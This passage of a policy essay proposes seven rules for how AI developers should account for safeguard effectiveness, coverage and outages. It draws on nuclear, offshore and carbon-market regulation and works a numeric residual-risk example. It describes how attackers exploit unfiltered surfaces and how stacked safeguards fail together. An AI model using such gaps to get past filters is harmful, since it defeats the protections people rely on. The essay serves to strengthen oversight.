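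The NRC distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Engineers may not know a number, such as how often a pump fails. They may have the wrong model of how an accident unfolds. Or they may have left something out, in which case nobody can say how large the error is. Anthropic's missing classifiers were an error of this last kind, because the company had not considered its feedback platforms a source of risk.

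The NRC could have allowed larger increases in risk, but chose not to because of these uncertainties and because new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry. It also asks for several layers of protection, known as defence in depth, so that an unforeseen failure in one layer does not cause a disaster. The argument for caution is stronger for AI because engineers have only a few years of experience with the most capable models.

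### Taking a protection away

In Britain, employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adopting any further safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, an October 2025 guide from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, condenses this into two questions: what more could the company do, and why shouldn't it?

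A company might argue that because its risk is now low, it can remove a protection to save money. Engineers call this reverse ALARP, and OGUK's *Guidelines on Risk Related Decision Making* (2022), written for the offshore oil and gas industry, include a section on avoiding it.

HSE took a similar line in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance for inspectors that it has since withdrawn. Relaxing a control was to be "exceptional", but might be justified if a substance turned out to be far less toxic than people had thought, or if far fewer people were now at risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, also withdrawn, quoted a principle that companies had to follow good practice regardless of their risk estimates. HSE is now reviewing its general ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001. ONR still does not usually accept less protection than current good practice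 provides, and does not generally excuse a lapse just because it was short.

Applied to AI, this approach would stop a company from using a better filter as a reason to drop its monitoring. It would still allow some relaxations. Anthropic could justify its narrower biology filter by showing that no more dangerous requests got through than before. OpenAI's clause about relaxing its safeguards after a rival's release is harder to defend by this standard, because a rival's carelessness doesn't show that OpenAI's own model has become less dangerous.

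The British approach works best in industries with settled good practice. AI has little of it, and ONR treats good practice as only a starting point when a risk is new.

### Newer carbon rules

Carbon markets have also moved towards cautious estimates. In 2021 governments agreed that baselines should be below business as usual under the Paris Agreement's Article 6.4 mechanism, the successor to the UN's Clean Development Mechanism. For example, a project developer can base them on the best-performing comparable plants, or on past emissions adjusted downwards. A project then earns credits for less than its most likely effect, which leaves some room for error.

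The Integrity Council, an independent body that assesses crediting programmes in the voluntary carbon market, calls for conservative estimates in its Core Carbon Principles. Where emissions savings could be reversed, the principles also call for measures to reduce that risk and compensate for any loss. AI companies can't compensate for a loss in this way, so an AI rule would have to stop counting a safeguard as soon as it lapsed.

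Caution also requires different assumptions for AI than for carbon offsets. The developer of a carbon offset project is cautious if it assumes that emissions would have been low without the project, whereas an AI company is cautious if it assumes that the new model's gross risk is high and that the old model's residual risk, the level the company promises not to exceed, was low.

### Seven rules for AI safeguards

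These practices suggest a standard for AI, with a rule for each way the risk accounting can go wrong. A safeguard that failed a rule might still be well worth having, but the developer couldn't use the unproved part of the safeguard's effect to justify a more dangerous model.

| Rule | Evidence that would satisfy it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed, published baseline | Risk estimates for the old and new models, dated before the safeguard tests | Running old models for comparison; less freedom to revise |
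| Effectiveness stated as a tested lower bound | Results against fresh attacks, by people who didn't build the safeguard | More testing and slower releases |
| Measured coverage on every surface | A list of every route to the model, with regular test prompts through each | Staff time; engineering work on awkward platforms |
| An expiry date and reports of lapses | Records of when the safeguard was working; regular retests | Repeated testing; restrictions on the model if a retest is late |
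| Internal and test settings included | Records of where the model runs with fewer safeguards, and what contains it there | Computing power for monitoring; slower research |
| No trading between kinds of harm | A separate account for each danger | Some releases fail even though their total benefits exceed their harms |
| A margin for unknown error | The company's record of past mistakes | Some safe models have to wait |

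Under the first rule, a company could still change its baseline, but it would have to show the result under both versions. After Anthropic reworded its threshold for new biological weapons, for instance, it would have had to state whether each later model crossed the old threshold as well as the new one. If a baseline contains details that would help an attacker, the company could give those details to a regulator and publish the rest.

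The second rule matters most when a company has run few tests. Suppose a filter stops 196 of 200 attacks. Its measured effectiveness is 98%, but a filter that really stops only 95.5% would do at least that well about one time in twenty. The company could claim about 95.5% with 95% confidence. To claim 98% with the same confidence, it would need roughly 460 attacks with only four misses. The standard could also copy the cap on the depot's alarm, for example by limiting the credited effectiveness to 90% for a safeguard that only its developer has tested. The exact cap would be arbitrary, but it would give the company a reason to let outsiders test the safeguard.

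A surface is any route by which people or software reach the model, such as an app, a cloud service or a contractor's tool. Under the third rule, a surface missing from the company's list would count as having no safeguard. The NRC similarly expects an analysis to describe the plant as its staff built and run it, which may differ from the design. Finding all the surfaces takes more work than testing them. Sending 20 test prompts a day through each of 50 surfaces would take only 1,000 prompts a day.

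Chemical engineers deal with some hazards that exist for only part of the year. AIChE's *Overview of conditional modifiers* says an analyst can lower the risk estimate to reflect this only if staff would find and fix hidden failures before the dangerous period begins. Similarly, an AI company should claim that a filter was working on a given day only if it would have noticed an outage. If a monthly test finds the filter off, the company should count it as off since the last successful test. A public report might direct attackers to the weakness, so the company could tell a regulator within days and publish the details after fixing it.

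The expiry date for a safeguard's test result might be six months after the test, or sooner if the company changes the model or someone publishes a new jailbreak. Without an expiry date, a company could keep relying on a result from before attackers learned how to beat the filter.

The fifth rule covers staff, contractors and outside testers because the developer decides what access they get, but it can't cover rivals. In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE asked companies to count any danger they shifted on to other people, but only as far as they controlled it. A developer can still argue about what attackers would do with a rival's model, but as a separate claim about marginal risk.

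The sixth rule still allows a company to release a model if it thinks the benefits outweigh the harm. The company would have to defend that decision openly as the lesser evil, without claiming that its safeguards had offset the risk.

The margin is the hardest rule to set, because it has to cover mistakes that nobody has found. A company could start with its own record. If its worst past estimate of residual risk was too low by a factor of two, it could keep new estimates below half the limit, though its next mistake might be larger. A company with no record should have to use a wider margin, since it has less evidence that its estimates are accurate.

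### A filter that claims 98 per cent

In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, a model with a gross risk of 5 replaced one with a gross risk of 1, and safeguards that prevented 98% of the harm kept the residual risk at 0.10. Suppose a company claims to have achieved this.

A verifier looks at the evidence. The filter stopped 196 of 200 attacks, so the verifier accepts a lower bound of 95%, rounding down. Test prompts show that the filter runs on 99% of the model's use. The records show that it was off for about eleven days in the past year, so it was in force 97% of the time. The verifier multiplies the three figures:

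0.95 × 0.99 × 0.97 = 0.912

The developer can therefore credit the safeguards with preventing about 91.2% of the harm, which leaves a residual risk of 5 × (1 − 0.912), or about 0.44.

| What the verifier has taken into account | Share of harm prevented | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| The company's claim | 98% | 0.10 |
| Tested effectiveness of 95% | 95% | 0.25 |
| Coverage of 99% | 94.1% | 0.30 |
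| Time in force of 97% | 91.2% | 0.44 |

Together, these seemingly minor adjustments make the residual risk more than four times what the company claimed. With these figures, the safeguards would keep residual risk at 0.10 only for a model with a gross risk of about 1.14, barely more than the old model's.

The table also shows that the company should spend money on the filter's coverage and time in force, not just on stopping more attacks. A perfect filter would still leave a residual risk of about 0.20, because it would be missing from 1% of use and off 3% of the time. If the company raised both coverage and time in force to 99.9%, a filter that stopped 98.2% of attacks would bring the risk back to 0.10.

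If the company had promised only to stay below a ceiling of 0.50, a residual risk of 0.44 would seem to pass. With a margin of two, the company would have to show a risk of 0.25 or less, so it would fail. Raising coverage and time in force to 99.9% would lower the risk to 0.26, and then raising the filter's tested lower bound from 95% to 96% would lower it to 0.21. The company could also limit who can use the model until it had made these repairs.

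### Attackers who look for the gap

Multiplying the three figures assumes that attackers are spread evenly over the model's use and the year. If they were, about 4% of the harm would fall where the filter is missing or off. But attackers, unlike failing pumps and valves, look for weak places in the defences and tell one another about them.

Let s be the share of potential harm that comes from attackers who reach the model without the filter. The residual risk is then:

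R = G × (s + (1 − s)(1 − e))

With G at 5 and e at 95%, the residual risk is 0.44 when s is 4%, about 0.73 when s is 10%, and 1.20 when s is 20%. In the last case, the new model is more dangerous than the old model was without safeguards, even though a filter runs on 99% of the new model's use.

A developer can't measure s from traffic records. A better test would be to hire several red teams, give them no inside information, and ask them to find a route without a filter. If two of ten teams succeeded, an assumed value of 4% for s would be hard to defend. Ten teams are too few for a precise estimate, and a determined state might do better than any of them.

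The same assumption causes errors when a company combines safeguards. Suppose refusal training stops 90% of attacks and a classifier, tested separately, also stops 90%. If the two fail independently, only 1% of attacks get past both. But a request disguised well enough to get past the model may well get past the classifier too. If half the attacks that get past the first safeguard also get past the second, 5% succeed, five times as many. The company can avoid this error by testing both safeguards together on the same attacks.

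### What current laws require

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), another version of the twelve-company study described earlier, explains that developers can show they comply by signing a code of practice. The code requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets certain criteria. It asks them to define risk levels in advance and to leave a safety margin that allows for doubts about how well their safeguards work. This comes close to the first and last of the seven rules, but developers choose the levels and the size of the margin.

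California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage risks from internal use. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. This rewards vagueness, because it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" safeguards than a promise of 99% coverage. All twelve companies in the study scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate.

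New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies on published frameworks. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under California's law. Neither state's law nor the EU code sets a minimum for how much harm a safeguard must prevent or how much of a model's use it must cover.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) goes further. It recommends that governments require a report at least every six months on the risk that remains after safeguards, covering internal use where appropriate. Developers would have to assess hacking separately, although Anthropic's own policy has no threshold for it. They would also have to publish an analysis when they release a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability, which would make it harder to relax a safeguard quietly.

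Anthropic's proposal would require developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but the definition covers only stolen or maliciously altered weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control that injures someone, and some kinds of deception by a model. A filter that had been off for eleven months would not qualify unless it led to one of these. Anthropic was well placed to notice this gap, because it published the proposal two months after switching on the missing classifiers on its feedback platforms and two months before telling the public about them. The fourth rule would have required a report as soon as the company found the fault.

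Anthropic also sets out ways for a government to block or restrict dangerous models, from fines to limits on models already in use. One option would let an agency act only on specific violations, such as a missing report or an outside evaluator's finding of significant risk, and not on its own view of the danger. The seven rules would suit that approach because an agency can check whether a company has tested every surface without judging how likely a catastrophe is.

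### Safety cases

Safety cases, the structured arguments that Google DeepMind prepares before some releases, come from older industries. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965. An AI company might argue that a model is safe to release because it can't help people build a weapon, or because its filters would stop those who tried to use it that way.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In aviation, engineers start the safety case during design and keep it up to date until the aircraft retires. An aircraft's safety depends on decisions made throughout its development, and passing a test flight is only part of the evidence. AI developers tend to start their safety cases when the model is finished, and to argue that they have looked for problems and found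 none. Feakins and colleagues warn that this could lead to "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms what the company had already decided.

The seven rules would help with part of this. An expiry date requires the company to revisit its argument after release, and including internal settings extends the argument to the period before release. But the rules don't cover decisions made during training, such as whether to leave dangerous biology out of the data. Leaving it out may improve safety more than any filter added later.

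Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety cases into fixed standards, because a good argument depends on the system and where people use it. A company could satisfy all seven rules and still overlook the main danger. The rules are best seen as a minimum for the evidence. The company still has to explain why that evidence shows this particular model is safe, and a reviewer still has to look for what is missing.

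### Is the precision false?

A sceptic could reply that nobody knows the gross risk of an AI model, so a residual risk of 0.44 is a guess stated too precisely. People in fields that already use such numbers treat them cautiously. Process Improvement Institute's *Lesson from Applying LOPA throughout the Process LifeCycle* describes LOPA results as accurate to within an order of magnitude, and only if the analyst follows the rules. The NRC calls the lines between its risk regions "intentionally blurry". ONR treats the decision as mainly qualitative and does not base it on a cost-benefit calculation alone. All these fields also have records of real failures to draw on, whereas AI companies are trying to prevent catastrophes that have never happened.

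The objection is right about G. If two analysts estimated gross risk separately and one arrived at 0.10 and the other at 0.44, the difference would mean very little.

But the company and the verifier in the example used the same figure for G, so G cancels when you divide one result by the other. The company claimed that 2% of the harm would remain and the verifier found 8.8%, which is 4.4 times as much whether G is 5, 500 or unknown. The verifier calculated its figure from attacks blocked, surfaces tested and days in service, all of which people can count. The weak point is still inferring harm prevented from attacks blocked. Testers can reduce the error in that inference, but not remove it, by reporting results separately for skilled attackers.

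Precise figures can also mislead because a company may work to improve the number instead of the safeguard. A filter trained on the test attacks would score well even if it failed to stop other attacks, so each round of testing needs new ones.

A regulator cannot tell from any of this whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which does depend on G. Where the uncertainty was large or the worst case very serious, HSE's withdrawn guidance required companies to adopt any measure that looked reasonable on its face. A regulator could do the same for AI by requiring filters on every surface and a working record of outages, whatever the company's risk estimate.
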